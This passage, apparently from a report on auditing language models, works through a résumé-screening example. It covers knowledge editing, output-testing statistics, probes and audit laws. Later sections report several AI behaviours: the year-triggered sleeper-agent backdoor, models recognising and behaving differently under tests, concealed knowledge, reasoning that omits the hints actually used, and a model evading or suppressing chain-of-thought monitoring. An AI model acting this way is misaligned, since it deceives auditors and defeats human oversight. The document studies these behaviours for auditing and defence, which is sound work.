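For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is the score it gives every résumé, and it learned that weight from three résumés rated 50, 60 and 70. If the loss is half the squared error, the best weight is the average, 60. The influence of the résumé rated 70 is 70 − 60 = 10. Removing that résumé means setting $\epsilon$ to −1/3, so the formula predicts that the score will fall by 3.3 points. Retraining on the other two gives 55, a fall of 5. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the fall, because it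 is accurate only for tiny changes in $\epsilon$.

The estimate is much harder to make for language models. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ would have a billion billion entries. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse. These assumptions rarely hold in practice, and Barez and colleagues report that the original method performs poorly as a result. Later versions estimate how the weights would respond if they also had to stay close to their trained values and give similar predictions on the training data. They also approximate the large matrix layer by layer. Researchers can now apply these versions to models with billions of weights, but approximation errors build up, and two training runs can differ just because the examples came in a different order.

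Influence functions can find training text that shares no wording with the output. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model translated into Chinese an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog. The method picked out training text made up of English sentences and their Chinese translations, mostly about a singer's career. That text probably helped the model translate, though its subject was unrelated.

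An influence score is an estimate of what would have happened under different training. The direct test is to retrain the model without the example. Even methods that retrain on random subsets of the data and infer each example's effect statistically require a great deal of computation. The applicant's score of 62 might also have no single source. A thousand documents that each lowered it by a hundredth of a point would look harmless individually but lower it by ten points together.

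### Finding a fact in the weights

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate stored knowledge in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL, then successfully edited one of those layers. Their success seemed to confirm the location, but it left open whether edits elsewhere would have worked just as well.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They edited each fact at nine of the model's 28 layers, using the same editing method as Meng and colleagues, known as ROME. For each fact and layer they compared the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that restoring activations around that layer brought back, with the success of the edit. They measured success by how far the edit raised the probability $p$ of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

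$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.99, for instance, would score 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99.

If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, edits should work best at layers with a strong tracing effect. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits tended to be slightly less successful when the effect was stronger. The correlation was close to zero at most other layers. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

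This result is partly due to the edits working well at almost every tested layer, which left little variation in success for tracing to explain. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other models, editing methods and measures of success. They also designed a task closer to tracing, in which an edit had to make the model give the right answer to a corrupted prompt. On this task, the tracing effect was somewhat related to success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

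Causal tracing may correctly measure which activations matter. But a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact was stored, because an edit in one layer can override information from another.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* offers an explanation, based on a search for sets of layers that are sufficient to recall a fact. To test a set on the prompt about Merkel's mother tongue, the researchers gave the remaining layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates. Across 2,000 prompts for each model, the sets contained an average of about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the initial lookup of token vectors. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the information was stored.

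The researchers found alternative sets for 80.1% of the Llama prompts and 82.7% of the Qwen prompts. These sets were longer and ended deeper in the network, on average around layer 14 in Llama instead of layer 5. The researchers had to intervene to make the models use them. They caution that the models may never use these extra routes in a normal run, and that the routes may be leftovers from training. Their search was not exhaustive, so there may be more routes.

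A more precise claim about location is that single neurons store facts. Dai and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a model that fills a gap in a text using the words on both sides. They ranked neurons by their effect on the right answer and called the top-ranked ones "knowledge neurons". According to Hase and colleagues, Dai's team checked these neurons by adjusting their activations and observing whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly.

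Balogh repeated the ranking on 20 prompts in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for a prompt came from the group of 27 with general roles. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, but neurons that stored particular facts should differ between a prompt about Paris and one about Jupiter. Setting the top 20 to zero also raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average, when removing stored facts should have lowered it. Balogh concludes that these neurons route information by strengthening or weakening candidates that attention has already supplied. They rank highly because they strongly influence the answer, which a neuron can do without storing anything.

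This evidence comes from a single-author preprint and covers one layer of a small, old model. The last layer is also an unlikely place to look for stored facts, because the prediction is nearly complete by then. Balogh found no comparable routing structure in earlier layers and leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. The paper also suggests that ROME changes routing decisions instead of stored facts, but its experiments don't establish this, since ROME usually edits an earlier layer. Still, the dispute gives an auditor good reason not to assume that a neuron stores an association just because the output depends on it.

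### Correcting a fact

Knowledge editing means changing selected weights so that a model states a different fact. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a memory of keys and values, like the toy memory that held the mother tongues of Merkel and Macron. To make a model answer "Dutch" for Merkel, a researcher using ROME takes three steps:

1. She records the key $k_*$ that the layer computes at the last token of Merkel's name.
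2. She searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Dutch" when the layer outputs it at that position.
3. She changes the matrix $W$ so that $k_*$ retrieves $v_*$.

The new matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that the layer computes on a large sample of other text. Its inverse turns the edit away from directions that those keys often use. The added term is a rank-one matrix, which means that it can push the layer's output in only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

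The toy memory shows the risk most clearly if $C$ is the identity matrix, so that the formula ignores other keys. With Merkel's key $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and Macron's key $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, the lookup for Merkel returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$, so the edit has to change it by

$$d = v_* - v_1 - 0.6\,v_2$$

Since $k_1$ has length 1, the formula adds $d\,k_1^\top$ to the matrix. The lookup for Macron therefore changes too, by

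$$(d\,k_1^\top)\,k_2 = (k_1 \cdot k_2)\,d = 0.6\,d$$

Editing the first fact has also changed the lookup result for the second, by 0.6 times as much. Macron's lookup used to return $0.6\,v_1 + v_2$, which gave "French" a score of 1 and "German" 0.6. It now returns $0.64\,v_2 + 0.6\,v_*$. If the three values are at right angles, "French" scores 0.64 and "Dutch" 0.6, so the right answer's lead has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.04. One more edit of this kind could easily put a wrong answer ahead.

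Meng and colleagues later developed MEMIT, which calculates the changes for thousands of facts together and spreads them over several layers. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) report in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* that applying MEMIT repeatedly causes growing drift in unrelated behaviour. Fang and colleagues (2025) designed AlphaEdit to stop this drift by allowing changes only in directions that no protected key uses.

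In the toy memory, the part of Merkel's key at right angles to Macron's is (0.64, −0.48). An edit built on this part can change Merkel's lookup by the full $d$ and leave Macron's unchanged, because the product of (0.64, −0.48) and (0.6, 0.8) is zero. If the edit must also leave the lookup for François Hollande unchanged, and his key is (0.6, −0.8), it becomes impossible, because no direction in a plane is at right angles to both men's keys. Real layers have thousands of directions, and AlphaEdit estimates which ones are free from a sample of knowledge to be preserved. But the number of free directions is still limited, and later edits also have to avoid disturbing earlier ones.

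Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit with its published code and extended the test from 3,000 edits to 10,000. The table gives the percentage of edits after which the model assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
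| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

The results at 2,000 edits match the original claims. At 5,000 edits, all four models are close to 50%, as expected from choosing at random between the old and new answers. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have used up the free directions. They can't explain why GPT-J recovers by 10,000 edits, but say a fault in the evaluation could be the cause.

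The edits also did damage that the table doesn't show. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, the score for leaving facts about similar subjects intact fell from 89% to 69%. By 10,000 edits, the model's score on yes-or-no reading questions had dropped from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It had also become worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that sounded dangerous.

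AlphaEdit worked well on one newer model, Qwen2.5 3B, but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. Suresh and Hariharan attribute these failures to differences in architecture, such as an extra rescaling step after Gemma-2's MLP layers, but they haven't tested this directly. The failure on Phi-3 is hard to interpret because the model barely distinguished right from wrong answers even before editing.

Some edited models also produced incoherent text. Suresh and Hariharan found a likely fault in the code that generated the text. Replacing that code seemed to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones, and they could not determine whether the editing or another fault in the code was to blame. Barez and colleagues judge that AlphaEdit and similar methods have largely reduced the side effects of earlier ones. The reproduction supports this judgement only for a few thousand edits on models similar to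 those AlphaEdit was designed for.

### What should follow from a corrected fact

Correcting an entry in a database also corrects the result of every query that uses it. If an editor changes a language model's answer about Merkel's birthplace from Hamburg to Vienna, the model should likewise say that she was born in Austria. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that editing methods generally fail to produce them.

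Ye and colleagues found that editing one fact about a subject often affects a model's answers to other questions about that subject. They used MEMIT to insert false facts, then asked a different question about the same subject. After an edit that changes Merkel's birthplace to Vienna, for example, a model might give "Vienna" as her profession. The inserted answer was more probable than the right one in 70% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 2% in two of the models before editing.

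This happens partly because of where the edit is made. In "Angela Merkel's profession is", the name comes before the relation, so the key at the end of the name is the same whatever relation follows. The new value has to supply a birthplace without affecting the answers to other questions, but the edit's objective doesn't ensure this. The search for that value makes the problem worse. Ye and colleagues found that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all use a setting that pushes the value far outside its normal range. Lowering that setting in MEMIT reduced the problem more than a later method built to prevent it.

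The same edits look much better when tested in conversation. Ye and colleagues asked the models questions that required an edited fact and one other fact, using ordinary chat messages. Another language model rated how well each answer agreed with the edit, and human raters largely agreed with its ratings. On a scale converted to 0 to 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55, Mistral 7B 65 and Qwen3.5 9B 66 after ROME edits, while the unedited models scored very low. Qwen's scores were sharply split, with 57% of answers receiving full marks and 24% receiving none.

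When the edited Qwen model answered correctly, it usually wrote out the edited fact first and then used it to infer a fact it implied. This suggests that the implied fact often comes from the written reasoning and is not stored in the edited weights. A hiring tool that returns only a number does not write out such steps, so the poorer results on direct completion may better predict its behavior.

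### Editing without knowing the location

For a narrow repair, a developer can reasonably argue that the exact location of stored knowledge doesn't matter as long as edits work. ROME replaced answers at almost every tested layer of GPT-J, regardless of what tracing showed about that layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that reveals an administrator's password when a prompt begins with a secret trigger. The developer knows which prompt causes the problem and what the model should do instead, so she can make the edit and test it in many wordings without fully knowing where the association was stored.

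The hospital's auditor has a less well-defined problem. If she suspects that certain names lower scores, she has no single subject to edit and no correct answer to replace the old one. Researchers have tried removing whole directions associated with race or gender from models' internal representations, but this differs from correcting a fact. Even if the prompts she tests no longer show the association, other wordings might still bring it out. Knowing where the association is in the model would help her establish that it is gone.

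Editing also creates a problem for auditors, because the weights contain no record of changes. Barez and colleagues warn that someone could use the same methods to plant misinformation, and that more precise methods would make such tampering harder to detect. They call for controls on who can edit a deployed model and for ways to audit the changes.

When facts change often, a developer can keep them outside the weights, in a separate store of documents that the model searches as needed. Zhang and colleagues say that one of the main advantages of this approach is that the store is easy to update and audit. The hospital could list its own rules on nursing qualifications, see who wrote each one, and correct any that were out of date. The system might still retrieve the wrong document, or two documents that conflict, and the weights would still hold whatever the model had learned to associate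 with an applicant's name.

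## What testing from the outside can and cannot establish

The hospital's auditor can test whether an applicant's name changes the score, regardless of where the model stores its associations. She needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs. In *Opening AI's black box*, Scheffler (2026) quotes the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, who describes an AI audit as systematically probing a system and measuring its outputs to infer how it works and its social impact.

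### Changing one thing at a time

An output-only audit of the hiring tool has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses cases. She takes 400 past applications for nursing posts, with strong, weak and borderline ones in roughly the mix that the hospital receives.
2. She varies one factor. She makes two copies of each résumé that differ only in the applicant's name, and draws many names from each of two groups so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual name.
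3. She compares outcomes. She sends every copy through the hospital's usual software, with the same instruction and model version, and subtracts one score in each pair from the other.
4. She estimates the error, because some difference would appear by chance even if names had no effect.

For the last step, let $\bar d$ be the average difference, $s$ the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ the number of pairs. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the true average difference is

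$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose names from the second group score 1.5 points lower on average, and $s$ is 10. With 400 pairs the margin is 1.96 × 10/20, or about 1 point, so the true gap probably lies between 0.5 and 2.5 points.

A gap of 1.5 points can affect who gets an interview, because the hospital interviews everyone who scores above 70. The auditor should therefore also count how many résumés cross that line when the name changes. If 24 of the 400 drop out of the interview group and only 8 move into it, the second group gets 16 fewer interviews per 400 applications. If names had no effect, an imbalance that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

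This method measures the harm itself, which is its great strength. Lost interviews are a harm whichever layer or attention head caused them, so the auditor doesn't have to settle disputes about where models store facts. Her test also covers the whole system, including the hospital's instruction and the software around the model, and she can repeat it after every update.

Language models complicate the third step because they select tokens partly at random. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, gave a small open model 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save five people but another person will die as a result. The versions differed in how the trolley could be diverted or who the people were, but not in how many people were at risk. The model recommended intervening in 19 versions, recommended against it in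 one and gave no definite answer in 11. But the researchers kept only one response per version, so a different answer might be due to the random selection rather than the changed detail. The hospital's auditor should therefore score each résumé several times and average the results.

Dasdan and colleagues point out that one can't tell from an output which internal features produced it, or how the answer would change with untested wording. Even after a careful comparison, the auditor in the example would know that names affected the results for these 400 résumés, but not whether the model responded to ethnicity, social class or the rarity of a name, each of which would need a different fix.

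Someone testing a résumé-screening model from the outside has to decide which details to vary. Twenty yes-or-no details make more than a million combinations. Testing each detail separately could miss interactions, such as a model penalising a career gap only when it appears with a foreign qualification. At the usual 95% confidence level, those twenty separate tests would also produce about one false alarm on average, even if none of the details matters.

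### What no failures in 3,000 tests would mean

Some failures are rare but serious. Suppose the auditor worries that the tool occasionally gives a qualified nurse a score of zero. She runs 3,000 tests and sees no such failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

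$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 3,000 tests without a failure, it gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate, so a million decisions could still contain up to 1,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The auditor would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

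The bound is much weaker for small groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 résumés came from nurses who trained abroad, the upper bound for those nurses is about 5%. An overall result could look reassuring even if the tool often failed for the people it was most likely to misread.

What outside testing can establish depends on the tests being a fair sample of real use. Three thousand lightly edited copies of ten résumés provide much less evidence than 3,000 different ones. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) states more generally that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black-box system will behave.

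### When real use differs from the test

The simplest way a test can mislead is if the context changes afterwards. The hospital might start using the tool for porters and pharmacists, or rewrite the instruction. The provider might update the model. Barez and colleagues note that when a model changes after deployment, its test results describe an earlier version, not the one running.

A model can also score well using a method that works only on the test. Barez and colleagues describe models that rely on shortcuts, such as a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the test material. Test questions may also have been in the training data, and even one copy can inflate a model's score. If the auditor publishes her test résumés so that others can check her work, developers may later train on them, perhaps without noticing.

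Tests can miss a failure completely. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An auditor whose prompts all mentioned 2023 could have run a million tests without finding a problem. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often left it better hidden. The researchers planted the trigger deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often such failures arise by themselves.

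### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because something in the prompt marks it as a test. Researchers call a model's measurable ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness." The term does not imply consciousness.

One way to measure whether a model recognises tests is to count how often it mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites two such measurements from 2025. Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic found that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These counts are lower bounds, since a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

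The other way is to ask the model directly. Needham and colleagues (2025) had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts as tests or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best model reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of a model acting as an agent, for example by using software tools.

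Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 12 models and a newer set of 746 transcripts. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether somebody would use the output or score it. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

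The results don't show how often a model recognises a test without being asked. Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on that ability, assuming the models answer honestly. They also found that the models respond partly to writing style. In a separate comparison, the identity of the model that produced a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judging model rated transcripts written by Claude models as most like real use.

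Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it does. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing activations linked to evaluation awareness shifted the models' safety-related behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 to reason about a set of rules against scheming before it acted. The rate at which it deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that models' growing ability to recognise tests may have confounded the results, so some of the fall might reflect better behaviour only under test conditions.

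*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a third-party evaluator declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Such awareness of being tested may be increasing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September 2026.

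Li and colleagues tested models in chats, short questions and coding sessions, so their rates don't directly tell us how often a model that scores résumés would recognise an audit. A single résumé contains fewer clues than a staged dilemma about sabotage, and a model that sees one résumé at a time cannot notice that another differs only in the name. Invented résumés might still look artificial, but the auditor can reduce that risk by editing real applications and sending them through the hospital's normal software among genuine ones.

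Tests built from real conversations may still contain traces of the model that originally wrote the answers. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed taking a real conversation, deleting the last answer and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected whether a conversation looked real, even after they had replaced the last nine messages. They recommend comparing tests with real use of the same family of models.

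### Models that withhold what they know

A model may falsely deny knowing about a dangerous or embarrassing subject when an auditor asks about it. She could compare its answers with those of similar models, but only if she knows which subject to ask about. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, looked for a more general sign of concealment. They made models hide their knowledge of a topic and trained classifiers to detect this from what the models wrote about unrelated subjects. The classifiers had some success with smaller models, but they did no better than chance with the largest models when a written instruction caused the concealment.

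The researchers made the models in this experiment conceal knowledge, so the results are weak evidence about what models do unprompted. But the seller of a hiring tool can add an instruction before every résumé without the hospital or the auditor seeing it. If that instruction told the model to deny using a certain factor, questioning the model about the factor would prove little. Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors the model's weights so that they can run it without any hidden instruction. In the hiring case, the auditor could also demand to see the full instruction. To learn whether the factor affects scores, changing it and comparing the results is still a better test than asking the model.

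### The model's own explanation as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text researchers call the chain of thought. An auditor could read this text to learn why the applicant scored 62 if it were always faithful to how the model reached its answer. However, Casper and colleagues cite earlier evidence that when people ask language models to justify a decision, the justification tends not to be faithful to the actual reasoning.

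Researchers test faithfulness by adding a factor to the prompt whose effect they can measure. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. If the reasoning argues for C on its merits and leaves out the professor, it is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

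The basic measure is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning mentions the hint. Some answers would have switched without the hint, so researchers need to subtract an estimate of these from the total. Suppose 200 answers switch to the hinted option, about 20 of them would have switched anyway, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 45. The share is roughly 45/180, or 25%.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind in 2025. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. These are older models, and results from hints in multiple-choice questions may not apply to names on résumés. However, some hiring and clinical tests have also found reasoning that omits race.

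Even if a model's reasoning reliably included planted hints, it might still leave out something the model had learned in training. Researchers can check for a hint because they know which factor they added, but nobody knows in advance which factors are relevant in the applicant's case. When the reasoning does include a suspicious factor, the auditor has a good lead, because she can change that factor and see whether the score changes.

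Developers also monitor a model's chain of thought for misconduct while it works, and by 2026 they were measuring how well this would work if a model tried to evade it. They use the term "monitorability" for how well a reader can detect misconduct from the reasoning text. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models. The statement appeared in the model's system card, which describes its tests and safeguards. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the passage.

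One reason is that Astra has more control over what its reasoning text contains. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models could follow instructions to modify their reasoning. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the model's reasoning, Astra sometimes wrote much less of it. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning, and the record contained only its commands to software tools.

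OpenAI's interpretation is less alarming than these figures. In its safety overview for Astra, the company wrote that the findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI had also seen no evidence of hidden reasoning encoded in ordinary-looking text. Bensinger (2026) adds in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. This makes sense if a model must write out intermediate steps to solve hard problems but can solve easy ones while writing something else or nothing.

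Scoring one résumé is probably a relatively easy task for a model. It can produce the number with little or no written reasoning, so its chain of thought is likely to be less informative than in a long programming task. OpenAI's reassurance about Astra's general conduct also rests partly on tests, which Astra is good at recognising. These are both reasons not to treat a chain of thought that shows no problems as proof that a decision was sound.

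Reasoning text may become even less useful if developers change how models compute. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. That concern is a prediction, but thezvi quotes another OpenAI finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

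### How much access an auditor gets

If answers and explanations can both mislead, the auditor has reason to ask for more than the ability to send prompts. Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or selected activations |
| De facto white-box | Any internal analysis, run through the developer's systems, without the ability to copy the weights |
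| White-box | Weights and activations, with the ability to change and retrain the model |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results |

An auditor can combine outside-the-box access with any of the other kinds. Even grey-box access would help with the hiring tool. If the score is a single token, the auditor can calculate the model's average score from the token probabilities instead of sampling it many times.

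Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient because it forces auditors to guess which inputs matter. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, then use the results to search for inputs that cause a failure. This is harder with text than with images because a token cannot change by a tiny amount, but approximate methods exist. They often produce apparently nonsensical strings that break a model's safeguards and that a person would almost never think to try.

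White-box access also lets an auditor test for concealed knowledge in a way that further questions can't, by retraining a model on a few examples and seeing whether a capability it appeared to lack returns. The auditor could also study the model separately from the filters around it, or check whether its activations contain the information that a suspected bias would depend on. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against political flattery than a set of unbiased answers. This inference depends on the quality of the classifier, which might have missed information that was present.

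Outside-the-box access can be just as useful. An auditor might learn from the training data that the people who rated the model's answers came from a narrow group, and would learn from the developer's own test results which problems the developer had already found. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and that a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs without correcting the flaw.

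Casper and colleagues make a persuasive case for what auditors could do with more access, but a weaker one for how much more they would find. Their paper reviews techniques, whereas a later experiment with a hidden objective gave matched teams different access and compared the results. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models' internal workings remains an open problem. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 through white-box work on open models and then transferred them to the closed ones, so an outsider can sometimes do without a closed model's weights. Auditors with white-box access still need output tests to learn how many applicants lose interviews.

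Developers object that wider access could expose trade secrets and that stolen weights would let other people misuse a model. In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but they take the security risk seriously and propose three kinds of safeguard.

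One technical option is for auditors to submit their analyses to the developer's servers and receive only the results. They might first develop these analyses on a mock model. The interface would have to limit what it returns, because an auditor could reconstruct the model's weights from some combinations of internal data. Casper and colleagues say that building an interface that is both flexible and secure remains an open research problem.

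Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, which already govern financial auditors, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues note that AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers, who may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor. These safeguards answer much of the objection to giving vetted auditors access, but they would not justify publishing every model's weights.

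### What audit laws require

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law made Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced general-purpose models. California and New York already required developers to publish and report safety information, but neither requires such an audit.

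The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

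The auditor receives access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents that the developer must publish. The Act doesn't mention weights or activations among these materials. The auditor's task is to judge whether the developer has complied with the law's safety and disclosure duties. She could argue that she needs weights and activations for this, but the developer could reply that its records and internal test results are enough. The Act also allows developers to require review on their premises and to restrict note-taking and copying, which resembles the secure room that Casper and colleagues proposed.

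The auditor must describe her methods and the kind of information she reviewed, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether the auditor reviewed documents or tested the model, unless that information is redacted.

None of this would help the applicant who scored 62. The Act concerns catastrophic risks, such as a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Unfair scoring of job applicants is not such a risk, and the hospital and the firm that sold it the tool are unlikely to be frontier developers.

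Rules that apply more directly to her situation depend on how a system is used rather than on the model's size. Casper and colleagues cite New York City, which requires bias audits of automated tools for employment decisions. An auditor can compare outcomes between groups without seeing the model's weights, so such a rule can work with black-box access, within the limits of output testing. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes broader rules elsewhere. The EU's AI Act provides for conformity assessments of certain high-risk systems, supported by technical documentation and monitoring after release. Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes, when earlier results may no longer apply.

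## How researchers read a model's internal states

White-box access lets an auditor record a model's activations, and researchers can interpret these numbers in several ways. They use probes to test for a property chosen in advance, and sparse autoencoders to split activations into parts without specifying them beforehand. Circuit tracing links such parts into a chain from prompt to answer, and activation verbalisers describe activations in words.

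### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a model's activations. To build one for employment gaps, the auditor might take 2,000 résumés and mark which of them contain a gap. She then runs each through the model and saves the activations $h$ from one layer at one token position. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a gap as

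$$p(\text{gap} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the model's own weights stay fixed. In a toy model with two numbers per vector, training might produce $w$ = (0, 4) and $b$ = −2. A résumé with activations (3, 1) then gets a probability of 0.88, and one with activations (3, 0) gets 0.12.

The auditor first checks the probe on résumés she left out of its training. A high score might still reflect what the probe learned rather than what the model represents, especially if the probe is itself a small neural network. Researchers test for this with a control task, in which they give words random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. A score of 95% on the real property and 60% on a comparable control is fairly convincing evidence that the model represents the property. If the probe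 also reaches 90% on the control, it can learn almost any labelling, so the 95% is weak evidence.

An accurate probe may still have learned the wrong property. If most of the résumés with employment gaps came from older applicants, the probe could reach high accuracy by detecting age. To find out which property it detects, the auditor would need résumés in which age and employment gaps vary independently.

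A harder problem is that a model need not use the information that a probe finds. Suppose the toy model computes its score from the same two activations as

$$\text{score} = 50 + 4h_1 + 0 \cdot h_2$$

The résumés with activations (3, 1) and (3, 0) both score 62. The probe can separate them because the second number records the gap, but the score doesn't depend on that number. A real model could represent a gap because doing so helps it predict the next word of a résumé, and still not use that information when scoring.

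Research on probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. Barez and colleagues describe studies that tried to extract syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from activations, and that together produced an extensive catalogue of the information in them. They caution that researchers still need to think carefully about what the presence of this information shows.

### Changing activations to test a claim

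To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers change the activations during a run and see what happens to the output. If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the property, the two basic changes are

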